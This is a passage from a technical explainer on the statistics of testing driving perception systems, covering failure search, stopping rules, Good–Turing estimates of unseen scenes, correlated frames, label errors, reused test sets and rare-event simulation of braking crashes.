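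The 89% applies to single answers, most of which may have been right in both versions. With 12 answers per scene, 1.3 would differ on average between the rendering and the photograph. Since one wrong answer makes a scene a failure, the figure does not show what share of the failures also occurred in the real car. The tester still has to reproduce each important failure with a real camera.

### What a failure proves

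One failure that recurs when the tester reruns the image disproves any claim that the system always works in the conditions shown. If the scene can occur in the operational design domain (ODD), the system's failure rate there is above zero.

Finding failures shows that the failure rate is above zero, but not how far above. Suppose one pool of a million frames contains 600 critical failures and another of the same size contains 60,000. A search that ranks all the failures first will find 100 failures in its first 100 labels from either pool, although the failure rates differ by a factor of 100. The yield of a search, meaning the share of labelled images that contain a failure, depends on how well the search works as well as on the system, as does the discovery rate that Hüger reported for RISC.

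The yield can also fall after a repair without the system becoming safer, for example if the new version makes the same mistakes with more confidence. Even the 30% for random scenes in the BMW trial is not a failure rate for real cars, because the random settings did not match how often real drivers go without seat belts or carry a baby in front.

### When to stop searching

Most search methods leave it to the tester to decide how many labels to buy. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStop*, proposed a rule based on costs. If a label costs c and finding a failure is worth v, another label is worth buying as long as the chance p that it reveals a failure satisfies

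p × v > c

The tester should stop when p, the chance that the next label reveals a failure, falls to c/v, where c is the cost of a label and v is the value of finding a failure. If a label costs $1 and finding a failure is worth $20, the tester should stop when p reaches 5%. The rule assumes that p falls as the search continues, which is plausible if the most suspicious images are labelled first. AdaStop ranks the images with DeepGini, estimates p as the share of failures among the last 20 labels, and requires at least 50 labels before stopping.

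Shen and colleagues tested the rule on three collections of small images showing everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and clothes (FashionMNIST). The networks misclassified between 4% and 15% of the images. With a threshold of 5%, AdaStop found 65–84% of these errors after labelling 9–31% of the images. On CIFAR-10, the most detailed test, it found 945 of 1,196 errors with 2,348 labels.

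Every threshold from 1% to 5% stopped the search at the same point. Shen and colleagues attribute this to sharp drops in the failure rate, but the window of 20 labels explains it too. The failure rate in a window of that size can only be a multiple of 5%, so any threshold up to 5% stops the search at the first run of 20 labels with no failures.

Such a short window contains too few labels to assess rare critical failures. If finding a failure is worth $10,000 and a label costs $1, the threshold is a failure rate of 0.01%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below that takes almost 30,000 random labels with no failures. With random draws from the example pool, AdaStop would stop after the minimum of 50 labels in about 99 runs out of 100, usually without having found a failure.

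One variant stops after 50 clean labels in a row. It had the best balance of costs and benefits on CIFAR-10, where it found 90% of the errors after labelling a third of the images. But 50 clean labels are weak evidence of safety even if the tester draws the images at random and fixes the number in advance. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then

1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

This is nearly a hundred times the failure rate of the example pool. Labelling until 50 in a row are clean provides even less evidence, because a system with a 5.8% failure rate will eventually produce such a run, after about 330 random labels on average.

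With ranked images, the tester can't claim even the 5.8%. In the CIFAR-10 test, about 118 errors remained among the 6,710 unlabelled images, a rate of 1.8%, but Shen and colleagues knew this only because the dataset was already fully labelled. Suppose a network misclassifies 1,000 of 10,000 images with near certainty. The ranking puts those images last, the search stops before reaching them, and more than 10% of the unlabelled images are misclassified. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not hold if failures form several separate clusters. Their rule is a reasonable way to decide when a search is no longer worth the effort, but it can't show that few failures remain.

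### Kinds of scene that nobody has listed

A search can also end too early because the pool, the tags or the scene generator lacks some kind of scene. A random sample can be used to estimate how often such scenes occur, even if nobody has thought of them. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the method in a 1953 paper and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose a tester draws n scenes at random and sorts them into kinds, such as "cyclist on a roundabout". Let p_j be the share of kind j in the operational distribution. The chance that kind j appears exactly once in the sample is n p_j (1 − p_j)^(n − 1), because any of the n scenes can be the one that shows it and the other n − 1 must show something else. Let K_1 be the number of kinds that appear exactly once. Adding up these chances over all kinds, listed or not, gives the expected value of K_1, and dividing by n gives

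E[K_1] / n = Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^(n − 1)

Each term on the right is the chance that the first n − 1 scenes do not include kind j and the next scene does. The sum is therefore the expected share of scenes of unseen kinds after n − 1 draws. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, gives the identity in this exact form. For a large sample, one draw more or less hardly matters, which leads to the Good–Turing estimate:

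share of scenes of unseen kinds ≈ K_1 / n

If any scene in the sample had been drawn last, it would have been of a new kind only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the sample. This is true of K_1 of the n scenes.

If 12 kinds of scene appear exactly once in a random sample of 1,000 scenes, about 1.2% (12/1,000) of the scenes the system will meet are of kinds not in the sample. This is a rough estimate, with a standard error of approximately √(K_1 + 2K_2)/n, where n is the number of scenes sampled and K_1 and K_2 are the numbers of kinds that appear once and twice. If K_2 is 8, the standard error is 0.53 percentage points and a 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.2%.

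A detector may handle many unfamiliar scenes correctly, so the 1.2% is not a failure rate. But if it failed in all of them, they would add 1.2 percentage points to the failure rate, an amount twenty times the failure rate in the example pool.

A kind that appears once or twice in the sample has hardly been tested either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to conditions with fewer examples than a chosen minimum, and applies it to sensor systems outside driving. In the example, kinds that appear exactly once make up about 2K_2/n, or 1.6%, of all scenes. If the tester wants at least two examples of each kind, about 2.8% of scenes belong to kinds with too few examples, including kinds absent from the sample.

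The estimate requires a random sample, which *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) also assumes when it applies the estimate to training data. If a tester picks one scene of every kind for diversity, every kind appears once and the estimate is 100%. If they instead collect 50 scenes of each kind on a list from the same pool, no kind appears just once and the estimate is zero. Consecutive video frames cause a similar error, because an unusual event that lasts two seconds appears in many frames and no longer counts as a kind seen once.

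The choice of categories matters just as much. Suppose the 12 kinds include a horse rider, a unicyclist and a person on stilts. If the tester puts all 12 into one "unusual road user" category, nothing appears only once and the estimate falls to zero, although the traffic is the same. If the tester also sorts scenes by the colour of people's clothing, hundreds of kinds may appear once and the estimate may exceed 30%. A useful category groups scenes that the detector is likely to handle in the same way. The tester should fix the categories before looking at the sample, because it is easy to merge awkward cases after seeing it.

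### Completeness of driving scenarios

Celin's thesis used related methods to assess whether a collection of driving scenarios is complete. It was written for StreetWise, a project that collects everyday traffic scenarios for testing automated vehicles, and it combined expert knowledge with estimators from biology to calculate how many classes of scenario exist. Biologists use such estimators to judge how many species a survey has missed. One standard formula, Chao's lower bound, estimates that there are at least K_1²/(2K_2) unseen kinds, where K_1 is the number of kinds seen once and K_2 is the number seen twice. With 12 kinds seen once and 8 seen twice, this gives at least nine unseen kinds.

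*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) instead treats the question as a coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many packets someone must buy to get every picture in a series. The method adds one imaginary category with a small share p_new to the known categories, then calculates how many random scenarios are needed for every category, including the imaginary one, to appear at least once with a chosen confidence. A dataset of that size should contain every category more common than p_new.

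This claim is weaker than it sounds because it considers only one hypothetical category. A category that makes up 0.3% of scenes has a 95% chance of appearing in 1,000 random scenes. If there are ten unknown categories of that size, the chance that all ten appear is only about 60%. Rarer categories can also add up, since 1,000 categories with a share of 0.01% each make up 10% of all scenes. Good–Turing estimation is more useful here because it estimates the total share of unseen categories, however many there are.

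### The heavy-tail objection

Koopman (2018), a self-driving car safety engineer, used two examples to show why a long test may not remove most dangers. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the developer tests it for a billion miles, repairing every problem that appears. The last row of the table is computed from his figures.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
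|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | all, about 10 times each | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after repairs | with luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost none | about 990 |

If there were many kinds of surprise, the developer would repair about 1,000 problems and make the car only 1% safer. Engineers call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because very rare events together account for much of the risk. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety only by test driving and fixing the failures that occur. He argued that cars also need a way to detect unfamiliar situations.

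Koopman still holds this view in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a more recent essay. He argues that there are too many rare situations to catch them all, partly because familiar things can combine in ways that change what a car should do. For example, a car at a fixed stop sign should stop and later drive on, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the sign, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. Koopman says robotaxi companies now rely on remote human assistants for such cases, which works only if the car detects that it needs help.

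The size of the problem in the example with 100,000 kinds depends on assuming that they are all equally rare and that each repair fixes only one of them. If training on horse riders also helps a detector recognise people on camels, repairs will achieve more than the 1% in the example. Koopman points out that retraining can fail to fix even the problem it was meant for, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's robotaxis learn to stop for school buses.

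A developer can see which of the two examples their system resembles by applying the Good–Turing estimate to failures from ordinary driving. It estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind as the share of observed failures that are the only one of their kind. In both examples, a billion miles produce about 1,000 surprises. With 100 kinds, almost none of these is the only one of its kind, so nearly all future surprises will be familiar. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 are, so about 99% of future surprises will be new. The estimate requires many failures that nobody searched for. A random sample of 1,000 frames from the example pool usually contains at most one failure, and an estimate from a single failure is always 100%, whether or not the tail is heavy.

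## Correlated frames, label errors and reused test sets

The formulas for upper bounds and confidence intervals assume that the labelled frames are independent, that the labels are right and that nobody has already used the sample to improve the detector. In practice, frames come from a limited number of drives, labellers overlook pedestrians, and developers test new versions on the images they already have. Each of these problems can make a detector look safer than it is, and label errors can also make it look much worse.

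### Frames from the same drive

If a tester draws 1,000 frames one at a time from the whole pool, the bounds hold for the pool no matter how similar its frames are. But testers often label whole video clips instead. They also usually want to make a claim about future driving, for which the pool is only a sample of drives.

Suppose a sample consists of clips with m frames each. Let σ² be the variance of the outcome in a single frame and ρ the correlation between two frames of the same clip. For rare failures, a correlation of 0.8 means that if the detector fails in one frame, it fails in about 80% of the clip's other frames on average. The variance of a clip's average combines m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

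[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the frames were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The effective sample size is the number of frames divided by the design effect. The table shows it for 1,000 labelled frames with a correlation of 0.8.

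| Frames per clip | Clips | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 1.8 | 556 |
| 5 | 200 | 4.2 | 238 |
| 20 | 50 | 16.2 | 62 |

If none of the 1,000 frames contains a failure, the zero-failure formula with an effective sample size of 62 gives a 95% upper bound of 4.7%, compared with 0.30% for independent frames. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) says that using an effective sample size in a binomial formula is only a first approximation. It recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each clip has its own failure rate. With 20 frames per clip and the same correlation, that model gives a bound of 3.3%.

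Both figures require a value for ρ, which the tester can't learn from a sample without failures. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends relying on the number of independent units instead, because the correlation is rarely known precisely. Here, 50 clean clips give an upper bound of 5.8% on the share of clips that contain a failure. If all clips have the same length, the share of failing frames can't be higher than the share of clips that contain a failure, so the 5.8% bound also holds for frames, whatever the correlation.

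The correlation can differ between pairs of frames. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026), a paper on tracking a vehicle's position, considers 1,000 successive sensor scans with a correlation of 0.99 between neighbours, which fades as the scans get further apart. The correct confidence interval is still 13 times as wide as the usual one, so the scans provide about as much information as six independent ones.

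Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show how much correlation between frames matters in driving tests. They studied a detector that finds cars with a laser scanner and rejects its own uncertain detections. They tested whether a rejection threshold chosen in one condition, such as clear weather, would keep the share of wrong detections below a limit in another, such as rain. When they counted every frame as independent, 168 of 240 tests gave a definite answer, but only 5 did when they counted each recorded sequence once.

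The strictest target limits were between 0.01% and 1%. The test data from nuScenes, a driving dataset, contained 67 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Even with no wrong detections, the lowest limit that the zero-failure formula gives at the required confidence is 5.4% for 67 independent scenes and 31% for ten rainy scenes.

### Sampling and resampling by drive

The remedy is to spread the labels over many drives. If the tester takes 20 widely spaced frames from each of 50 drives, the correlation within a drive may be only 0.05, and the 1,000 frames give as much information as 513 independent ones. Drives differ in length, so a tester who takes the same number of frames from each has to weight each drive's results by its length to estimate the rate per frame.

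The tester can calculate an interval by resampling whole clips or drives, a form of bootstrapping. From a sample of 50 clips, a program draws 50 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the failure rate. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting dangerous currents at beaches, resamples its 71 test videos this way because models tend to succeed or fail on whole videos. *FactorJEPA* (2026) resamples cities first and then the videos within each city.

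A sample of 50 clips with 20 frames each might contain 20 failures, all in the same clip. Treating the frames as independent gives an interval of 1.2% to 3.1% for the failure rate, while resampling clips gives 0 to 6%. Even this is too narrow, because the exact interval for one failing clip in 50 is 0.05% to 10.6%. Resampling needs more than a handful of clips with failures, but it works well when there is enough data. In simulations of speech recognition errors, *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) found that about 95% of the intervals from resampling blocks contained the true value, compared with far fewer from resampling single utterances.

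Separate drives can still pass the same places. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, examined a standard benchmark for systems that plan a car's path from its sensor data. Nearly 90% of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. The researchers trained each system twice, once on the original training data and once on data from other places, and tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, none of which were in either training set.

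The three systems that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, on a scale of 100, when they had not trained at the test locations. A system without sensors, which can't recognise a place, scored only 1.5 points lower. For two of the three systems with sensors, the share of scenes with a score of zero roughly doubled, from 5.4% to 10.6% and from 2.7% to 5.5%. Almost all of the difference came from places that a training drive had passed.

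Earlier work found the same problem in systems that draw road maps (*Localization Is All You Evaluate*, 2023). Abrecht and colleagues note that Cityscapes avoids it by assigning each city to either training or testing. Whether overlap between training and test locations is a flaw depends on what the test is meant to show. A taxi fleet that will only drive the streets it trained on should be tested there, but the result is weak evidence of how it would perform in another city.

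### Label errors that look like failures

Suppose 0.05% of frames contain a true critical failure and another 0.5% contain a labelling mistake that looks like one, such as a box around a shop-window dummy that the detector rightly ignored. Among 100,000 frames, the tester will count 550 failures, eleven times the true number, and 500 of them (91%) will be labelling mistakes.

If the tester knows how often such mistakes occur, simple algebra can correct the rate. Let q be the measured failure rate, f the share of failure-free frames that the labels wrongly count as failures, and s the share of true failures that the labels reveal. Then q = s × p + f × (1 − p), and the true rate is

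p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This correction works for common errors but not for rare ones. Suppose the true rate is 0.05%, s is 100% and f is assumed to be 0.5%. The formula gives the right answer only if f is actually 0.5%. If f is 0.45%, the estimate falls to zero, and if f is 0.55%, it doubles to 0.1%.

Having a second person check every apparent failure is safer. For 100,000 frames this takes 550 checks, which is little work compared with the original labelling. However, the checks cover only frames where the label and the detector's output disagree. If the labeller and the detector both miss a pedestrian, the label and the output match, and nobody looks at the frame again. The pedestrians a tired labeller misses are often small, dark or half hidden, so the detector is likely to miss them too.

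These hidden failures weaken a guarantee because the upper bound on the failure rate must be divided by the share of critical failures that the labels reveal. If that share is half, a sample of 1,000 independent frames with no observed failures supports an upper bound of 0.60% instead of 0.30%. The tester needs an estimate of s for the pedestrians that the detector misses, since figures for all pedestrians will usually be too optimistic.

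### How many objects the labels lack

When Penquitt and colleagues relabelled four datasets, experts searched about 500 to 600 images from each for unlabelled objects. The last column of the table gives the missing objects as a share of the original labels, counting only those that were at least 40 pixels high and that annotators clearly recognised.

| Dataset | Objects missing from original labels | Missing after relabelling | Large, clear objects missing |
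|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% |

The KITTI figure is so high partly because the experts also counted objects in regions that the original labellers had marked to be ignored. The last column is more relevant to a test of critical failures, because a pedestrian close enough to be in danger fills many more than 40 pixels. But even 2.4% is large when the tester wants to measure a miss rate of 1% or less.

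The labels also change the scores. The detector YOLOv8-L scored 74.7 out of 100 on KITTI's original labels and 26.7 on the new ones, while its score on Cityscapes rose from 38.1 to 44.4. The detectors' ranking stayed largely the same, so incomplete labels may be good enough for choosing between detectors but not for measuring how well one performs.

Penquitt and colleagues also tested automatic ways to find the label errors. Reviewing every box that a detector proposed but the original labels lacked would find 98–100% of the known errors, but only one box in 50 to 250 would be a real error. The best alternative was to review the boxes in order of the detector's confidence. On Cityscapes, at the cutoff that best balanced errors found against false alarms, this found 44% of the errors, and 28% of the reviewed boxes were real errors. Other methods designed for the task did worse, although some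 had performed well on artificial errors.

In their 2025 study of KITTI pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues concluded that low-quality label correction adds more errors than it removes. They found that between 18% and 49% of pedestrians had a missing or badly placed box, depending on how small or doubtful a figure they counted. Their quickest check was to ask eleven people whether a box showed a pedestrian, which took 38 seconds per box in total and introduced several hundred new errors. Their most careful labels took 125 seconds per box to check.

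### Labels drafted by a model

Many labelling projects save time by having a model draft the labels for annotators to correct. If the detector under test drafts them and annotators accept every draft, its measured miss rate is zero. In practice annotators correct some drafts, but checking the drafted boxes is a different task from searching the image for pedestrians without a box. Drafting the labels with a second detector helps only with pedestrians that it finds and the tested detector misses.

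There is some evidence that people defer to suggestions. Penquitt and colleagues found that suggesting a class raised the share of annotators who chose it by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO and by 7 points in Pascal VOC, but had no such effect in KITTI. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), however, students corrected many of a model's wrong suggestions about short texts. Annotators in these studies chose a class for something they were already looking at. The effect is probably larger when the suggestions omit a pedestrian's box, because nothing draws the annotator's attention to the pedestrian. A tester can measure the effect by having people label a random part of the sample without suggestions.

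### Double labelling and audits

Two people who label the same frames independently can estimate how many objects both have overlooked. Suppose labeller A finds a pedestrians, labeller B finds b, and c of them are the same. B has found a share c/a of A's pedestrians. If B finds the same share of all pedestrians, the total number is

N ≈ a × b / c

Biologists use the same method to estimate animal numbers, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many they catch again. If labeller A finds 90 pedestrians, labeller B finds 80, and 75 of these are the same, the estimated total is 90 × 80 / 75 = 96. Together the labellers found 95 different pedestrians, so they both missed about one.

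The estimate is too low if some pedestrians are hard for everyone to find. Suppose a set of frames contains 80 pedestrians whom every labeller finds and 20 whom each labeller finds only half the time. On average, A and B each find 90, with 85 in common, and the formula gives a total of 95.3. Together they have found 95, so the tester would conclude that almost nobody is missing, when five are. A third labeller helps a little, but information that doesn't depend on how visible the person is in that frame helps more. A pedestrian behind a van may be in plain view two seconds later, or may show up in the laser scan.

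An audit can also estimate the remaining label errors. After building their careful KITTI labels, Penquitt and colleagues had experts search 200 random images and found two possible omissions among 379 pedestrians, or 0.5%. With so few cases, the 95% upper bound is about 1.7%. The experts could also have overlooked people, and the error rate could be low across all pedestrians but high among the few the detector missed.

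### Testing again after a repair

Suppose a detector has a failure rate of 1%, and a random sample of 1,000 frames reveals ten failures. The developers retrain the detector until it handles those ten frames correctly, and a second test on the same sample finds no failures. If the retraining fixed nothing else, the true failure rate is still almost 1%, but the zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of 0.30%. The formula no longer applies because the retrained detector was certain to pass this test, whatever its failure rate on other frames.

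Developers can also overuse a sample without ever seeing its images. Suppose a company tests 20 versions on the same 2,995 frames and releases one that passes without a failure. If all 20 have a failure rate of 0.1% and fail independently, each has a 5% chance of passing, and there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

Keeping the sample sealed prevents most of this. The tester runs each version on the sample and tells the developers only whether it passed. To allow 20 attempts with an overall error of 5%, the tester applies the same Bonferroni correction used for claims about many slices, which raises the number of labels from 2,995 to 5,989. The correction holds even if the developers change the detector after each attempt, as long as they stop at the first pass. Until then, they learn only that each version failed, so they would build the same series of versions whichever frames were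 in the sample.

Allowing 20 attempts only doubles the number of labels needed, but a sealed sample has other drawbacks. A good detector is less likely to pass the larger test. With a failure rate of 0.01%, it has a 55% chance of passing with 5,989 frames, compared with 74% with 2,995. The developers also can't learn from the failures, because they never see them. Once they do, the sample can no longer support a guarantee, though it remains useful for training and for checking that old faults have not returned.

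The alternative is to draw a new sample for each release. With twelve releases a year and 2,995 labels per release, labelling takes one person about 36 weeks a year. The new frames should come from new drives, because frames from old drives may be near-copies of those the developers have just used for the repair.

Patel and Jung took similar precautions, choosing each threshold on one part of the data and testing it on another. They repeated the split five times, but point out that agreement among the five splits gives no stronger guarantee than a single split, because all five use the same recordings.

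### Rankings that depend on the sample

Even comparisons between methods can depend on the test images. In *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025) compared five active-learning methods, which choose the images that people label for training. They ranked the methods by how well detectors performed when trained on the images each method chose, then repeated the ranking on 100 random subsets of the validation set, each a tenth of its size.

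Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of methods and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Between the subset rankings and the ranking on the full validation set, tau ranged from 1 to −1. The rankings on the full validation sets also differed from the ranking on CODA, a separate driving dataset with different conditions. Tau was −0.2 for KITTI and −0.6 for BDD100K, another driving dataset. Five methods make ten pairs, so −0.6 means the two rankings put eight of the ten in opposite order.

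Part of this is ordinary noise. The KITTI subsets had only about 150 images each, and some methods differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues conclude that a one-point difference, which is common in published comparisons, may not show that a method is better.

They suggest evaluating on the subset whose objects most resemble those in the target dataset. This raised tau to 0.6 for KITTI and 1.0 for BDD100K, which is promising, but there are only two cases. The method also requires labels from the target dataset. If some subsets reverse the ranking, a developer who chooses the subset after seeing the results can make almost any method rank first, so the subset has to be fixed before anyone trains a detector.

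## Simulating failures too rare to observe

A camera that records 20 images a second gives a vision system many chances to detect a pedestrian, so a single miss seldom causes a crash. A run of misses is more dangerous, but it can be too rare to appear in any sample small enough for people to label. Testers can instead use the labelled frames to learn when the system makes errors, then simulate how often those errors combine to cause a crash.

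### Perception error models

A perception error model takes the true contents of a simulated scene and returns what the detector would probably report. In the definition given in *CoPEM* (2022), it stands in for both the sensors and the detector, and it can remove an object from the scene or shift its position. The simulator therefore doesn't need to produce realistic camera images. The tester proceeds as follows:

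1. Run the detector on labelled real images and record which objects it finds.
2. Note properties of each object that a simulator also knows, such as its type, its distance and how much of it is hidden.
3. Fit a model that predicts the probability of detection from these properties.
4. At each time step of a simulated drive, use this probability to decide at random whether the car detects each object.
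5. Let the car's control software brake or drive on, and count the crashes over many runs.

The model uses every labelled object, including those the detector found, so a small sample provides more information than it would if the tester only counted crashes. But the model can only account for properties that somebody recorded. According to *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), some earlier models also take the weather into account.

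### Emergency braking with a simulated detector

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, applied this approach to automatic braking. They ran the detector YOLOv3 on KITTI images and matched its boxes with the labels, which gave them 37,498 obstacles. They then trained a small neural network to predict whether YOLOv3 would detect an obstacle, using 14 numbers describing the obstacle's type, position, rotation and visibility. The network did this only moderately well, giving a detected obstacle a higher probability than a missed one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

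They put this model into CARLA, a driving simulator. One car follows another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind, until the front car stops abruptly. The rear car brakes hard if the error model reports an obstacle within 10 metres. A gap of less than two metres counts as a crash.

In 10,000 ordinary runs there were no crashes. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore made misses artificially likely and corrected for this with importance weights. The weight of a run is a product over all its time steps:

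weight = Π (probability under the error model / probability under the altered model)

If a miss has a probability of 2% under the error model and 50% under the altered one, it contributes a factor of 0.04 to the likelihood ratio. Ten such misses contribute 0.04^10, or about 10^−14.

A program trained the altered model in ten stages of 100 runs each. After each stage, it ranked the runs by how close they came to a crash and adjusted the detection probabilities to make runs like the most dangerous ones more common. The final version left these probabilities almost unchanged while the cars were far apart and lowered them where a miss could cause a crash.

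| Method | Runs counted | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection by coin toss | 1,000 | 748 | 5 × 10^−44 |
| Adaptive sampling | 100 | 52 | 5 × 10^−15 |

The coin toss produced the most crashes, but its estimate was useless. It caused misses at every distance, even where they made no difference, so its crashes were extremely unlikely under the error model and had tiny weights. Adaptive sampling found crashes that were far more plausible, although its standard error was still three quarters of the estimate. Ranking the runs in two other ways gave estimates of 2 × 10^−15 and 7 × 10^−15. This agreement suggests that the sampling worked, but all the estimates used the same error model, so it doesn't test that model.

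A probability of 5 × 10^−15 is not credible as a claim about a real car. For a given obstacle type, position, rotation and visibility, the simulation treats misses in successive frames as independent. A real detector may miss the car ahead throughout an approach because of something the model omits, such as low sun or an unusual trailer. If that happened in one approach in a million, the crash probability would be about one in a million, which is 200 million times the estimate. The 37,498 obstacles would probably include no example of such a failure. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model omits weather and time of day and that their method assumes well-calibrated detection probabilities.

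### One in a million in six steps

Subset simulation, which Au and Beck published in 2001, reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. In the braking scenario, the tester could run 1,000 simulations and record the smallest gap between the cars in each. If the gap falls below 8 metres in 100 of them, the probability of a gap that small is about 0.1.

The tester next makes small random changes to these 100 runs, keeping only versions in which the gap stays below 8 metres, until there are 1,000 again. (A standard procedure, Markov chain Monte Carlo, makes the changes in a way that preserves the relative frequency of different runs.) Suppose the gap is below 6.5 metres in the most dangerous 100 of the new runs. The probability of a gap below 6.5 metres is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The tester repeats this until the threshold reaches the two metres that count as a crash. If this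 takes six steps, the crash probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

The fraction in the last step is rarely exactly 0.1. If 300 of the final 1,000 runs end in a crash, the estimated crash probability is 0.1^5 × 0.3, or three in a million.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of runs that ordinary simulation and subset simulation need. Ordinary simulation needs about 100/P runs to estimate a probability P with a relative error of 10%, which is 100 million runs for a probability of one in a million. Subset simulation with 20,000 runs per step needs about 120,000 runs for the same probability. If those runs were independent, the standard error would be about 5% of the estimate, but it is larger in practice because the altered runs resemble one another.

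The method needs a number that measures how close each run came to failure. The gap between two cars is an obvious choice for braking, but no equally obvious measure exists for how close a detector came to missing a pedestrian completely.

### Learning what leads to failure

Wang and colleagues designed SCARCE to learn such a measure from examples. An encoder turns each input into a feature vector, and a formula they call a ruler scores how close that vector is to those of known failures. Subset simulation then uses this score instead of a measure that an expert has to devise.

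The vision experiment testing SCARCE estimated how often a classifier misreads handwritten digits after small random changes to the image. The reference rate for each image came from one million altered versions, and the average over 100 test images was 0.403%. The five best versions of SCARCE estimated this average at 0.402% to 0.403%, while traditional subset simulation gave 0.964%. The average error per image was about 400 to 500 times smaller with SCARCE.

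That ratio comes from a narrow comparison. The traditional method used settings from SAFARI, a 2023 tool for testing explanations of a model's decisions, and Wang and colleagues attribute the method's large error to a badly placed threshold. SCARCE also needed about 50% more classifier runs than the traditional method. The 0.4% rate is high enough that, by the 100/P rule, ordinary simulation could estimate it to within 10% with 25,000 runs. The experiment shows that SCARCE can be accurate, but not that it saves much work when the failure rate is one in a million.

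For a pedestrian detector, a greater obstacle is that the ruler needs labelled failures to start from, and a small random sample contains few. A safety claim also needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true probability, which SCARCE's mathematical guarantee doesn't provide. It ensures only that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability.

Other methods aim more to generate failures than to measure their frequency. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiFS, which trains a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, to produce disturbances such as errors in the observed position of another car. In each round, DiFS simulates the effect of 10,000 disturbances and retrains the model on those that came closest to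 causing a failure.

In one test, a car had to cross a junction while the disturbances altered its view of another car over 24 time steps. Ordinary simulation took six million runs to estimate the failure probability at 0.02%. For a simulated lunar lander, estimating a failure probability of 0.00006% took two billion runs and 520 days of computing. DiFS was limited to 100,000 runs per problem. Delecki and colleagues report that it produced more varied and realistic failures than two earlier methods, which would help an engineer looking for weaknesses. However, the disturbances came from an assumed distribution, not from measurements of a real detector's errors.

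### What more simulation runs cannot add

Suppose a tester labels 1,000 random frames that each contain a pedestrian, and the detector misses 50 of them. The miss rate is 5%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.35 percentage points. A crash requires three misses in a row, so the chance of a crash depends on how likely one miss is to follow another, which the tester can't estimate from these single frames.

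| Assumption | At a miss rate of 3.65% | At 5% | At 6.35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 0.005% | 0.0125% | 0.026% |
| Misses always come together | 3.65% | 5% | 6.35% |

Even if misses are independent, uncertainty in the labels makes the result vary by a factor of five. The two assumptions give results that differ by a factor of 400. A simulation that assumes a 5% miss rate and independent misses accounts for neither source of uncertainty. After 100 million runs, it will give a probability between 0.0123% and 0.0127%, but this interval reflects only the simulation's randomness.

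Longer runs of misses make the uncertainty much worse. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker, which remembers objects from earlier frames, loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses are independent, the same 1,000 labels leave the probability of 14 in a row uncertain by a factor of more than 2,000. With 100,000 labels, the factor would still be two.

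Real misses tend to persist. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) compares two error models for laser scanners on cars that supply data to traffic lights. Both detected a similar number of vehicles on average, but one missed vehicles at random, while the other imitated lasting effects such as a lorry blocking the view. The lasting gaps impaired traffic-light control more than the random ones did. In driving simulations, *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) likewise found that the longer an error persisted, the more it affected safety.

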